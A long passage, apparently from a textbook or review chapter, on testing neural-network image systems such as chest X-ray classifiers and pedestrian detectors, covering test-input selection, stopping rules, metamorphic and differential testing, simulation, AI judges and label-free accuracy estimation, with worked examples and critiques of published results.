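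The inputs with the highest surprise scores are not always the most useful to label. Kim and colleagues note that a picture of a traffic sign would score as very surprising for a network that classifies animals, but would be irrelevant to testing it. Similarly, an X-ray of a knee might rank near the top in a pool of chest films. Such images are worth removing from the pool, but labelling them doesn't help testers learn how the classifier performs on lungs. Calculating surprise also requires the training images and access to the network's neurons, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not get.

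### DeepGD and the risk of finding one fault many times

If the detector is unsure about every wheelchair user, a list of images sorted by DeepGini score may begin with 40 of them. After the first few, more labels reveal almost nothing new. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore designed DeepGD to look for a set of images with both a high average DeepGini score and high diversity.

They measure diversity on visual features from a separate network, as in the clustering described earlier. For two images with feature lists A and B, the diversity is:

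(A · A) × (B · B) − (A · B)²

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. For the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diversity is 1 × 1 − 0, or 1. For the nearly identical features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), it is 1 × 1.01 − 1, or 0.01. A determinant extends this calculation to larger sets and is zero if two images have the same features.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so DeepGD searches with a genetic algorithm. It begins with 700 random sets, each as large as the labelling budget. In each round, it combines the images with the highest DeepGini scores from two sets, then replaces a few images that have low scores and add little diversity. DeepGD keeps the better sets for the next round. After 300 rounds, it picks a set that balances uncertainty and diversity well.

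Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared the share of faults that each method found, using five networks and four sets of small images and counting each cluster of similar mispredictions as one fault. DeepGD consistently found the largest share, by up to 4 percentage points over the next-best method. This lead is small, and the comparison may favour DeepGD. The same feature network was used to measure diversity in the search and to form the clusters, so DeepGD was searching for the kind of variety that the researchers later counted. A fairer comparison would use unrelated features for the clusters.

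Choosing inputs for diversity alone finds hardly any more mispredictions than choosing them at random. Zhang and colleagues tried the same diversity measure without the DeepGini score on classifiers of digits, film reviews and Android apps. With an average of 125 labels, it found about 16 mispredictions, as did random choice.

### Skipping labels at Hyundai

Carmakers can also use these scores to decide which images not to label. Kim and colleagues tested this on a Hyundai network that assigns a class to every pixel in images from fisheye cameras on a car. They had 16,549 labeled training images and 2,186 labeled test images, so they could check what a tester would have missed by skipping some of the labels.

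Comparing each new trace with every training trace would have been too slow, so the method summarised the training traces of each class by their average and spread, and measured how far a new trace was from the average relative to the spread. For example, if a single neuron's outputs for vehicle pixels averaged 10 in training, with a standard deviation of 2, an output of 16 has a surprise of 3. The method processed about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249 for the likelihood-based version, and the two ranked images almost identically.

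Each image received a surprise value for each class, averaged over a sample of pixels. The researchers compared this value with the overlap (IoU) between the area the network assigned to the class and the labelled area. The rank correlation would be −1 if the most surprising image always had the smallest overlap, and 0 if there were no connection:

| Class | Test images containing it | Rank correlation |
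| --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 2,186 | −0.72 |
| Road markings | 1,022 | −0.61 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.56 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.46 |
| Areas outside the road | 1,058 | −0.22 |

Kim and colleagues then simulated leaving the least surprising images unlabeled and accepting the network's output for them as correct. When they left up to half of the images unlabeled, fewer than 5% of those had an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. Labeling half the test set would cost about $14,000 to $28,000 at the public prices quoted earlier.

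This trade-off is good for deciding which images to label next during development, but less reassuring as evidence of safety. If a tester skipped half of the 972 images with vehicles, a rate just below 5% would leave up to 24 images in which the network got the vehicle area badly wrong. A car missing from the output has an overlap of zero and counts the same as one with a badly drawn outline.

An image can pass even when the network misses a vehicle, because the overlap is calculated over all vehicle pixels in the image together. Suppose the network outlines a nearby truck of 20,000 pixels perfectly and misses a distant car of 400 pixels. The overlap is 20,000/20,400, or 0.98.

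The method adds to the risk because it scores new images by sampling pixels from the classes that the network *predicted*. If the network mistakes a car for road, the image has no vehicle pixels to sample, so the error can raise the surprise score only through the road class.

Most of the least surprising images showed plain road without shadows or other vehicles, while the most surprising ones had complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night. It makes sense to skip images of empty road, unless an image had low surprise because the network failed to detect something in it. Whether this could happen with a pedestrian is unknown from this study, since the dataset had no pedestrian class.

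A tester can check for such losses by labelling a random sample of the skipped images. If the tester labels 300 of the 1,093 skipped images and finds no serious errors, the rate of serious errors among all of them is probably below 1%, and the tester has still avoided labelling the other 793.

Kim and colleagues also used surprise to choose images for retraining, with less success. When they added 1,675 images with vehicles to the training set, the average overlap for vehicle bodies rose from 0.383 to 0.433 with surprising images, 0.431 with unsurprising ones and 0.425 with random ones. With 5,025 extra images, the random ones gave the best result. They retrained the network only once on each set, so differences this small could be due to chance.

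### Fifteen methods on the same tasks

The largest recent comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 15 selection methods in 30 settings, 22 with classifiers and eight with networks that output a steering angle. In 17 of the settings, the researchers changed the test inputs or their mix, for example by blurring images or using apps from later years. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. These are the averages for four of the methods on the 22 classification settings:

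| Method | Mispredictions found | Clusters found | Error in estimated accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 16 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Diversity alone | 16 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 6.9 | 35.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | 10.2 | 73.1 |

Distance-based surprise found almost seven times as many mispredictions as random choice and was in the best group in 21 of the 22 settings. It took about ten minutes of computing to choose 200 inputs in every setting of a dataset, compared with less than one minute for DeepGini. Reading two chest films takes longer than that, at six minutes each, though Zhang and colleagues treat the extra computing time as a serious trade-off.

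The lead is smaller when measured in clusters rather than mispredictions. On one network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, distance-based surprise found 123 mispredictions in two clusters, while a method that mixes uncertain inputs with random unfamiliar ones found about 35 in 7.5 clusters. A developer looking for separate faults would have learned more from the second method's results.

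Some of the results for surprise are so good that somebody should repeat them independently. On another film-review network, 99% of the inputs selected by surprise were mispredictions, and on Android apps from 2019, all of them were. Both tasks have only two classes, so a tester could have reversed the network's answers on those inputs and been right almost every time without any labels. About half of the film reviews selected by DeepGini were mispredictions, as expected for inputs where the network gives both classes similar probabilities. A repeat should confirm that the program measured surprise against the class that the network predicted. If it used the true class, the score could find mispredictions very well in an experiment, but nobody could calculate it for unlabelled inputs.

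The last column of the table shows that the same labels can give a misleading failure rate. One digit network was right on 98.7% of its test images but on only about 48% of those chosen for high surprise. Weighting, as in the estimates described earlier, cannot correct this because it requires every image to have had some chance of selection, and images below the surprise cut-off had none.

Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the four methods designed to estimate accuracy did better than random choice on classifiers. The comparison seems unfair to DeepEST. On a digit network with an error rate of about 5%, about 30% of the images DeepEST chose were mispredicted, and the reported error in its accuracy estimate was about 25 points. Ignoring DeepEST's weights, which are meant to correct for this oversampling of mispredictions, would produce the same error. The other results are better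 evidence that testers gain little from specialised methods at these budgets, since random choice already estimated accuracy to within 2 points on average.

Retraining on the mispredictions found by surprise-based selection lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 points, while the best selection methods for repair raised it by more than 4 points.

Distance-based surprise and DeepGini need classes, so they could not be used on the steering networks. For those networks, choosing inputs for high neuron coverage found the most mispredictions, an average of 66 compared with 38 for random choice. This is one of the better results for neuron coverage, which has done poorly elsewhere, but it comes from a single kind of task. The count is also an average over 11 definitions of a misprediction, the strictest of which counts any deviation from the recorded steering angle.

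None of the 30 settings involved medical images or boxes around objects. The networks were small, with about 7,000 to 19 million weights, and many of the images were handwritten digits. A tester of the X-ray classifier can conclude from this study that the choice of method matters a great deal, but should try two or three methods on already labeled films before trusting any ranking.

It also makes sense to split the labels, for example by using 200 of 300 on the films with the highest scores and the other 100 on films drawn at random from the whole pool. The random films give an unbiased but rough estimate of the failure rate. Only they could reveal a confident misprediction with a low score, although a sample of 100 will usually miss such errors if they are rare.

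### AdaStop and the decision to stop

All these methods require the tester to set the labelling budget. AdaStop, which Shen and colleagues presented in a 2026 preprint, determines during labelling when to stop. If a label costs c and finding a misprediction is worth v, another label is worth paying for as long as its chance of revealing a misprediction is above c/v. For example, if a label costs $1 and finding a misprediction is worth $20, the break-even chance is 5%.

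Nobody knows the chance for the next label, so AdaStop estimates it from the most recent ones. It sorts the pool by DeepGini, labels at least 50 images from the top and stops when:

(mispredictions among the last 20 labels) / 20 < c / v

On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, AdaStop stopped after labelling 2,348 images, or 23.5% of the pool. By then it had found 945 of the 1,196 mispredictions, or 79%. At the assumed prices, these were worth 18,900 dollars and the labels cost 2,348 dollars, for a net value of 16,552 dollars. Labelling the whole pool would have given a net value of 13,920 dollars. On two other sets of small images, AdaStop found 65% and 71% of the mispredictions with 9% and 12% of the labels.

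Shen and colleagues tried break-even rates from 1% to 5%, and AdaStop stopped at the same point every time. They attribute this to sharp drops in the rate of finds. A simpler explanation is that the misprediction rate among 20 labels can only be a multiple of 5%, so the only possible rate below 5% is zero. For any break-even rate above 0% and up to 5%, AdaStop therefore follows the same rule, which is to stop after 20 labels in a row without a misprediction.

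A run of 20 labels without a misprediction can easily happen by chance. If one label in ten reveals a misprediction, twice the break-even rate, such a run will occur after about 72 labels on average. This happened in the experiments when the images were in random order. About 12% of labels revealed a misprediction from beginning to end, so labeling the whole pool would have been worthwhile, but AdaStop stopped after about 110 labels on average, having found 1.2% of the mispredictions.

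The DeepGini run on CIFAR-10 also ended too early. Shen and colleagues compared AdaStop with rules that wait for longer runs without a misprediction:

| Stopping rule | Share of pool labelled | Share of mispredictions found | Net value in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaStop, last 20 labels | 23.5% | 79.0% | 16,552 |
| 50 in a row without a misprediction | 32.9% | 90.1% | 18,272 |
| 100 in a row without a misprediction | 56.1% | 98.8% | 18,015 |
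| Label everything | 100% | 100% | 13,920 |

Between the first two stopping points, labeling 940 more inputs revealed about 133 more mispredictions, a rate of 14%, which is nearly three times the break-even rate. AdaStop stopped at the same point with a window of 50 labels as with 20, so the rate dipped there, but it soon recovered.

The window size matters most where a single miss may kill someone. Suppose a label for a chest film costs 15 dollars. If the hospital values finding a misprediction at 300 dollars, the break-even rate is 5%. If it values finding a missed collapsed lung at 150,000 dollars, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and the tester should be willing to keep labelling for a very long time. With a window of 20, AdaStop would stop at the same film in both cases. The window would have to hold more than 10,000 labels to distinguish a rate below 1 in 10,000 from zero, and the whole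 pool of films is smaller than that.

Giving every misprediction the same fixed value is also questionable. The fortieth missed wheelchair user then counts as much as the first, although a misprediction with a new cause could be more useful to developers than all the others together. Developers can't tell from a run of 20 correct answers whether such a misprediction remains further down the list.

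When inputs are ranked by the network's uncertainty, its confident mistakes end up at the bottom of the list. Under the most cautious rule that Shen and colleagues tried, labelling stopped only when a statistical upper bound on the rate of finding mispredictions fell below 5%. By then, 60.3% of the pool had been labelled and 99% of the mispredictions found. About 12 remained among the 3,970 images that the network was most confident about, or one in 330. Missing them does no harm when the images are photographs of animals and vehicles, but a detector with the same pattern would have its most confident misses in the unlabelled part of the pool.

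Before accepting a decision to stop labelling, a tester can label a random sample of the remaining images. AdaStop left 7,652 CIFAR-10 images unlabelled, including 251 that the model mispredicted. A random sample of 300 would have contained about ten mispredictions, enough to show that the search had ended too soon.

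## Checking outputs without human labels

People still have to label test images, however carefully a tester chooses them. Several methods avoid this labeling. A tester can compare a network's outputs on two versions of an image, compare two networks' outputs on the same image, build a scene whose contents are known, have another AI model judge the output, or predict accuracy from the network's confidence. Each method misses certain errors, often the ones a tester most needs to find.

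### Metamorphic testing

A tester who does not know the right output for an image may still know how the output should respond to a change in the image. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule of this kind. *DeepRoad* (2018), a method for testing networks that steer cars, gives the general form:

p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

Here p is the program, i is the input, f is a change to the input, and g is the matching change to the output. For a program that calculates sines, one relation is sin(−i) = −sin(i). If the program returns 0.5 for 30 degrees and −0.4 for −30 degrees, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can see this without knowing the sine of 30 degrees.

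*DeepTest* (2017) applied the idea to three steering networks that had finished in the top six of a competition run by Udacity. Adding rain, fog or blur to a camera image does not move the road, so the steering angle should stay nearly the same. Requiring exactly the same angle would be too strict, since a car can safely take a bend at slightly different angles. The method therefore accepts the network's angle θₜ on the altered image if:

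(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ, which sets the tolerance. This relation does use human labels, but they cost almost nothing, because the car records the driver's steering while it films the road.

The tolerance can be very wide. Steering angles ran from −1 to 1, where 1 meant 25 degrees, and a network called Chauffeur had an MSE of 0.06. If that error is on the same scale, a λ of 5 accepts any angle within √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55 of the driver's, or about 14 degrees.

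With the tolerance λ set to 5, *DeepTest* reported 6,339 mispredictions across the three networks. The researchers reviewed them and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance. For fog alone, the method reported 9,018 mispredictions with λ at 1 and 2,801 with λ at 10. The totals are also a poor guide to the number of faults, since 4,112 of the 6,339 mispredictions came from one network in fog and may have a single cause.

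Some image changes, such as a large rotation, can alter the correct steering angle. To avoid testing with such changes, *DeepTest* leaves out any simple change that moves a network's average error too far from its error on the original images. But this filter can't distinguish them from changes that preserve the correct angle and still cause large errors on almost every image. If a modest increase in brightness caused large errors on most images, the filter could remove the tests that reveal this fault.

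Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested traffic-light detectors in *TigAug* using two kinds of relation between changes to an image and the detector's output. Adding rain, snow, fog, lens flare, blur or wrong exposure should not change the boxes and colours the detector reports. Changing the lights should change the output to match. For example, the program cuts a red light out of the image, fills the hole, turns the light green, flips it to keep the lamps in the right order, and pastes it back. The detector should then report a green light in the same place.

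People had already labelled the original images, and the program derived the labels for the altered ones. Each labelled image gave up to 12 more tests, which took an average of 0.88 seconds each to make. Across four detectors and two sets of street images, average precision fell by a mean of 39.8%. Motion blur and rotating the traffic lights by 90 degrees lowered it most, by about 64% each. The detectors missed lights, reported the wrong colour and mistook the rear lights of cars for traffic lights.

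However, students who inspected the altered images judged an average of 27.9% of them unnatural. The rate was below 10% for rain, exposure, blur and scaling, but 32% to 56% for the other changes. The inspection took two person-months. Lu and colleagues conclude that testers can use the images without removing the unnatural ones. Their results support this for retraining, where removing those images made little difference. The support is weaker for testing, because the original detectors' precision fell by less when the unnatural images were removed. The 39.8% figure therefore partly reflects unrealistic images.

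For the chest X-ray classifier, a tester could cover the text marker at the edge of each film. The marker has nothing to do with the lungs, so the score should barely change. If the score drops from 0.35 to 0.12 and the hospital's threshold is 0.2, covering the marker has changed the classifier's answer. DeGrave and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in networks trained to detect COVID-19. Digitally erasing a chest drain would test for another shortcut, but a radiologist would have to confirm that the collapsed lung was still visible.

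Other changes to a film need more care. Brightening it can wash out the faint line that reveals a small lung collapse, and the score should then drop. Mirroring it keeps the collapsed lung but puts the heart on the wrong side, which is rare in real patients, so the tester would learn little about ordinary films from a changed score.

The largest gap in metamorphic testing is that it misses faults when the network makes the same mistake on both versions of an input. Suppose a tester runs the pedestrian detector on 1,000 unlabelled frames, each showing one pedestrian, and on a darkened copy of each. The detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of the originals and 50 of the darkened copies, including 18 frames where it misses the pedestrian in both. The test flags 34 frames, 32 where the detector misses the pedestrian only in the darkened copy and two where it misses the pedestrian only in the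 original. The 18 frames missed in both versions pass because the detector outputs "no pedestrian" each time.

The relation exposed only two of the 20 mispredictions on the original frames. Its violation rate of 3.4% does not estimate either of the miss rates, 2% and 5%. The test is good at finding pedestrians whom the detector loses in the dark, but useless for people it never recognises, such as wheelchair users. Comparing each output with a label for the original frame would catch those misses, but somebody would have to draw the boxes for the labels.

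### Differential testing

*Differential testing* runs two or more programs that do the same job on the same input and looks for different answers. Programmers have long used it on ordinary software such as compilers. In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks and added a search that alters images until the networks disagree:

1. Take an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class c.
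2. Pick one of the networks, j, at random.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the other networks become surer of class c and network j becomes less sure.
4. Repeat step 3 until network j gives a different answer from the rest.

Step 3 tries to increase this quantity:

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c], summed over all networks k except j

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c for image x, and λ₁ sets how much weight the search puts on changing network j's answer. The full version also includes a term for neuron coverage, which this example omits. Suppose λ₁ is 1 and three networks call an image a car with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, where the third is network j. The quantity is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.0. If darkening the image changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.85 and 0.3, the quantity rises to 1.4, so the search continues to darken the image.

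The program finds the direction by calculating how the quantity would respond to a small change in each pixel. Training uses nearly the same calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the image. To keep the images plausible, the search may only brighten or darken the whole image evenly, cover one rectangle, or add small black spots that resemble dirt on the lens.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. Starting from 2,000 images, they found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three steering networks. Across all tasks, the search took less than a second per disagreement on a laptop. In one example, a network steered left along the road in the original image but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker copy.

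These counts measure how easily the search can make the networks disagree, not how often any of them would be wrong on the road. They also do not show the number of separate faults because, as Pei and colleagues point out, tiny changes to one such image can produce many others with the same cause.

When classifiers disagree about an altered image that still has a single correct class, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which one. Pei and colleagues labeled such images by majority vote to retrain digit-recognition networks, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with other added images. But if two of three networks make the same mistake, they outvote the one that is right, just as the retina specialists outvoted the only one of them who had noticed a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

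Disagreement between networks can also help find bad training labels. In another experiment, the researchers trained one digit network on correct labels and a second on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. However, the method used a network trained on correct labels, which a tester would rarely have.

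The method works only if the networks differ. When the training sets of two digit-recognition networks differed by one image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. With a difference of 100 images it needed an average of 616 steps, and with 10,000 images it needed 257.

If all the networks make the same mistake, the search cannot find it. Pei and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because most networks are built and trained independently. But their own three steering networks were hardly independent, since they were variants of one design trained on the same Udacity images. Networks from different companies may also be trained on similar images, and some images are hard for all of them.

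Suppose the X-ray classifier is wrong on 200 of 10,000 unaltered films (2%), and a second classifier makes the same error on 100 of them. Comparing the two can expose at most the other 100 errors. If the second classifier is wrong on 3% of the films, it also makes 200 errors that the first does not make, so the two disagree on 300 films. Radiologists would have to read all 300 to learn which classifier was wrong on each. At six reader-minutes per film, this takes 30 reader-hours and costs $4,500 at the rate assumed earlier, compared with $150,000 for all 10,000 films.

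The tester cannot work out the classifier's error rate from the 3% disagreement. The two classifiers' error rates must add up to at least 3%, so at least one of them is 1.5% or higher, but there is no useful upper limit. If both classifiers also gave the same wrong answer on another 5% of the films, they would still disagree on only 3%.

### Simulated scenes and generated images

A simulator doesn't need a second opinion because it holds the position of every object before it draws the image. It can calculate a pedestrian's height in the image from the camera's focal length, measured in pixels:

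height in pixels = focal length × real height / distance

If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 42.5 pixels high in the image at 40 metres and about 21 at 80 metres. The simulator can also determine which parts of the pedestrian a parked car hides, so it can draw a box around the visible part, the whole body or both, as the labelling guide requires. If the guide changes, a program can recalculate every box.

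Simulation can reveal both mispredictions and system failures, and it can repeat a dangerous scene without putting anyone at risk. Testers can also make rare dangers common, which is known as accelerated testing. To turn the results back into a rate, they weight each collision by how often its scenario occurs on the road, divided by how often it occurs in the simulation:

estimated collision rate = (1/n) × Σ y × p/q

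The sum runs over n simulated trips. For each trip, y is 1 if the car hits someone and 0 if it doesn't, p is the probability of that scenario in real traffic, and q is its probability in the simulation. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van on one real trip in 10,000, and the simulator includes this scenario in half of its trips. Of 1,000 simulated trips, 500 include the child, and 10 of those end in a collision. Each collision counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate of such collisions is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two per million trips. If the simulator included the child only as often as real traffic does, a tester would expect one such collision in 500,000 trips.

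The estimate depends directly on p, which has to come from observing real traffic. If children actually run out on one trip in 2,000, the true rate is ten per million and the estimate is five times too low. Scenarios that nobody thought of have a q of zero, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

A simulator also cannot show errors caused by anything it leaves out, however many miles are simulated. Volvo's 20 simulations of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, so they tested how the emergency brake would respond to correct information but not whether the car would have recognised the woman. A simulator with clean lenses and soft light would not reproduce the glare and dust in the Tesla crashes.

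Testers can measure how well a simulator predicts real results by staging some of its scenes on a test track and comparing the outcomes scene by scene. Comparing only the totals can be misleading. Suppose the detector misses a dummy in 10 of 50 simulated scenes and in 10 of the same 50 scenes on the track. Both miss rates are 20%, but if only two scenes are missed in both settings, the overlap is no better than chance, and the simulation has failed to predict eight of the ten misses on the track.

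Image generators can make scenes look more realistic than hand-built 3D models do, but the labels are less certain. If a tester asks for a street with a half-hidden child, the generator may not draw one. In earlier experiments, generators frequently failed to preserve the correct label.

Generated chest films have the same problem, and fewer people can check them. If a tester requests a film showing a slightly collapsed lung, the request serves as the label, but a radiologist has to confirm that the collapse is there and looks real. A generator trained on hospital films may also copy misleading patterns from them. If most of the collapsed lungs in its training films appeared with chest drains, it may draw drains too, and a classifier that relies on drains to detect collapse would pass the test. Generated films can be useful for varying one feature at a time, but the failure rate measured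 on them can't be taken as the rate for the hospital's patients.

### AI models as judges

Vision-language models take images and text together, so a tester can show one a street scene with the detector's boxes and ask whether any pedestrian has no box. For the X-ray classifier, the tester can ask the model whether an image shows a collapsed lung and compare its answer with the classifier's. The vision-language model is also a neural network, and it can be wrong for many of the same reasons as the network under test.

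Agreement with people is a natural way to evaluate a judge, but it can be very misleading when mispredictions are rare. Here are two imaginary judges who assess 1,000 outputs, of which people have found 20 to be wrong:

| | Judge that always answers "correct" | Judge that examines the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mispredictions found | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | 0 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
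| Agreement with people | 98% | 94.6% |

The first judge has the higher agreement but is useless. The second would reduce the outputs that people have to check from 1,000 to 64, but would miss five mispredictions. A tester needs to know both how many mispredictions a judge finds and how many correct outputs it rejects. These figures apply only to the task used to measure them. A model that reliably recognises rain in a street scene may still overlook a distant pedestrian, and success with street scenes is no evidence that it can interpret a chest X-ray.

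A medical model may also answer without using the image, as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. A tester can check whether a model used as a judge does this by replacing each image with a blank one. If most verdicts stay the same, the judge is relying on the wording of the question or on how common each answer is.

A judge may also share the classifier's weaknesses. The chest X-ray models tested by Yang, Liu and colleagues tended to miss disease in marginalised groups. If the judge and the classifier both do this, the judge will mark the classifier's misses as correct, and the test will undercount mispredictions in these groups.

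For the same reason, a judge's verdicts cannot replace a measured failure rate. The second judge in the table rejects 6.4% of outputs, more than three times the true misprediction rate of 2%. Prediction-powered inference can correct the estimate using human verdicts on a random sample, but the judge adds little precision if it is wrong more often than the network it judges. The judge is more useful for suggesting which outputs people should look at first.

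### Predicting accuracy from confidence

The last group of methods is meant to estimate a network's accuracy on new images without judging any single output. A hospital might want such an estimate for its own images before paying radiologists to label any.

A simple method estimates a classifier's error rate on unlabelled images from its confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use labelled images from development to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of images below it equals the known error rate. The share of new, unlabelled images below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 labelled images. If its confidence is below 0.8 on 50 of the 1,000, the threshold is 0.8. If 120 of 1,000 images from a new hospital fall below 0.8, the estimated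 error rate there is 12%.

The method assumes that the threshold has the same meaning at both hospitals. In tests on a wide range of shifts, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift, because the same unlabelled images can be consistent with different error rates.

A small example shows why. Suppose a classifier flags every film with a thin line near the edge of the lung. In development, 100 of 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung. The line appeared on 80 of their films and on 90 of the 900 others, so the classifier made 20 misses and 90 false alarms, an error rate of 11%. At the new hospital, 310 of 1,000 films have the line. There are at least two possible explanations:

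- The line has the same meaning as before, and 80 in 170 films with a line show a collapsed lung. The classifier then makes about 164 false alarms and 17 misses, an error rate of 18%. This is called *covariate shift*.
- More patients at the new hospital have a collapsed lung, 300 instead of 100, and the line appears as often as before in sick and healthy patients. The classifier then makes 70 false alarms and 60 misses, an error rate of 13%. This is called *label shift*.

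The unlabelled films look the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish 18% from 13%. A third possibility is that the new scanner draws a line on healthy lungs, which could make the error rate much higher. To choose between these explanations, the hospital would have to label some films or know why its films differ.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Aries*, use a different measure of confidence. They run the network 50 times on each image with randomly chosen neurons switched off and record how often it gives its most common answer. They assume that images with similar consistency have similar accuracy, sort the labelled images into groups by consistency, and measure the accuracy of each group. They then make two estimates for the new images:

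- The first gives every new image the accuracy of its group.
- The second multiplies the old accuracy by the ratio of new to old shares of fully consistent images.

The final estimate is the average of the two. Suppose 80% of the labelled images are fully consistent, and the network is right on 99% of these and 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy on the labelled images is then 93.2%. If 70% of the new images are fully consistent, the first estimate is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 70%, or 90.3%. The second is (0.7/0.8) × 93.2%, or 81.6%. The average is 85.9%.

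Hu and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four networks, without human labels, on small photographs with 13 kinds of distortion, such as fog, blur and added brightness. Their estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.03 to 2.60 percentage points. They were closer than those of other label-free methods in 50 of 52 cases. In 96 of 128 cases, they were also closer than those of methods that used 50 to 180 human labels.

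These results are impressive, but they seem to depend on two errors cancelling out. For the two networks tested on the harder set of photographs, each of the two estimates was wrong by more than 7 points on average, with the first nearly always too high and the second nearly always too low. These errors may not cancel out at a new hospital.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, brightening the photographs broke the method's main assumption. One network's accuracy on fully consistent images, where its predictions seemed most certain, fell from 99.57% to 95.10%, so its error rate on them rose elevenfold, from 0.43% to 4.90%. The method's average error also depended on the number of groups and was 0.61 points with 50 groups but 2.62 with 10. The researchers recommend 50 based on the same experiments, which may make the method look better than it would on new data.

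A network that screens for a rare disease is trained mostly on healthy patients, so it tends to be too confident when it answers "healthy" and not confident enough when it answers "sick". In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence separately for each predicted class. If the network averages 99% confidence in its "healthy" answers but is right 97% of the time, one version of their method subtracts 2 points from its confidence in those answers. If it averages 60% confidence in its "sick" answers but is right 70% of the time, the method adds 10 points.

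Li and colleagues tested their method on everyday photographs and on pictures of skin lesions from seven sources outside the training data, with 197 shifts in all. Correcting each class separately reduced the average error of the estimates from 6.64 to 5.81 points for accuracy and from 20.40 to 14.96 points for sensitivity. Averaging several kinds of confidence score improved the estimates further. The paper presents the method as a tool for safe deployment, but with an error of 15 points, a hospital could see an estimated sensitivity of 90% when the true sensitivity is 75%.

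Sensitivity is hard to estimate this way because it depends on very small probabilities. Suppose the X-ray classifier correctly flags 81 collapsed lungs and leaves 9,500 films unflagged. If the network assigns each unflagged film a 0.2% chance of showing a collapsed lung, the estimate is 19 missed cases and a sensitivity of 81%. If it assigns 0.4%, the estimate is 38 missed cases and a sensitivity of 68%.

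The correction can also fail when the mix of patients or objects changes greatly. When Li and colleagues tested networks only on the two classes that were rarest in training, the correction reduced the average error in estimated accuracy only from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

Other work has more limited aims. *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (2025) uses UniverSeg, a general-purpose network, to estimate the quality of outlines that another network draws on medical scans, and reports accurate estimates on six datasets. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) only ranks networks. It compared six chest X-ray models under three changes of hospital. At best, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the models' true performance ranking, which means only two neighbouring models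 were in the wrong order. Such a ranking could help a hospital decide which model to test first, but even the best of the six might not be good enough to use.

All these methods can miss a confident error. If the pedestrian detector gives wheelchair users a 99% probability of being background, adding 100 images of them to the pool will raise the estimated accuracy even though the detector misses every one. A sudden drop in estimated accuracy is still a useful warning that the images have changed and that some of them need labels.

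### What people still have to check

The substitutes differ in what they can find and in how much human work they leave:

| Substitute | Can it reveal mispredictions? | Can it estimate a failure rate? | Human checking still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metamorphic relation | Yes, if the output changes when it shouldn't, or fails to change when it should | No | Approve each kind of change, inspect altered images and decide which output is wrong |
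| Second network | Yes, unless both make the same error | No, only a minimum for the two error rates combined | Label the images on which they disagree |
| Simulator | Yes, in the scenes it contains | Yes for simulated traffic, but for real roads only with realistic scenes and frequencies | Observe real traffic and repeat some scenes on a track |
| Generated images | Yes, if the image is valid and matches its label | No | Check at least the apparent mispredictions |
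| AI judge | Yes, if it does not share the error | Only with human verdicts on a random sample | Check its rejections and a random sample of what it accepts |
| Confidence-based estimate | No | Yes, if the shift fits its assumption | Label a random sample of the new images |

A tester can combine a substitute with random sampling to find mispredictions and estimate the error rate. In the example with two X-ray classifiers, radiologists read the 300 films on which the classifiers disagree and find 100 errors by the one under test. They then read 300 films chosen at random from the 9,700 on which the classifiers agree. Both classifiers will be wrong on about three of these, which implies about 97 such errors among all 9,700. The estimated error rate is (100 + 97)/10,000, or just under 2%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

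Reading 600 films drawn at random from the whole pool would give about the same precision but reveal only about 12 errors instead of 103. Either way, reading the films takes 60 hours and costs $9,000. Without the second 300 films, the tester would have found nearly as many errors but would have estimated the error rate at 1%, half its true value.

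## Judging whether the testing is enough for release

Before a hospital uses a classifier that was wrong on about 2% of films in testing, somebody has to judge whether that error rate is acceptable and whether it will hold for the hospital's own patients. This person may be a safety engineer, a government official or a head of radiology, who often took no part in the testing and has only the documents to go by.

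### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

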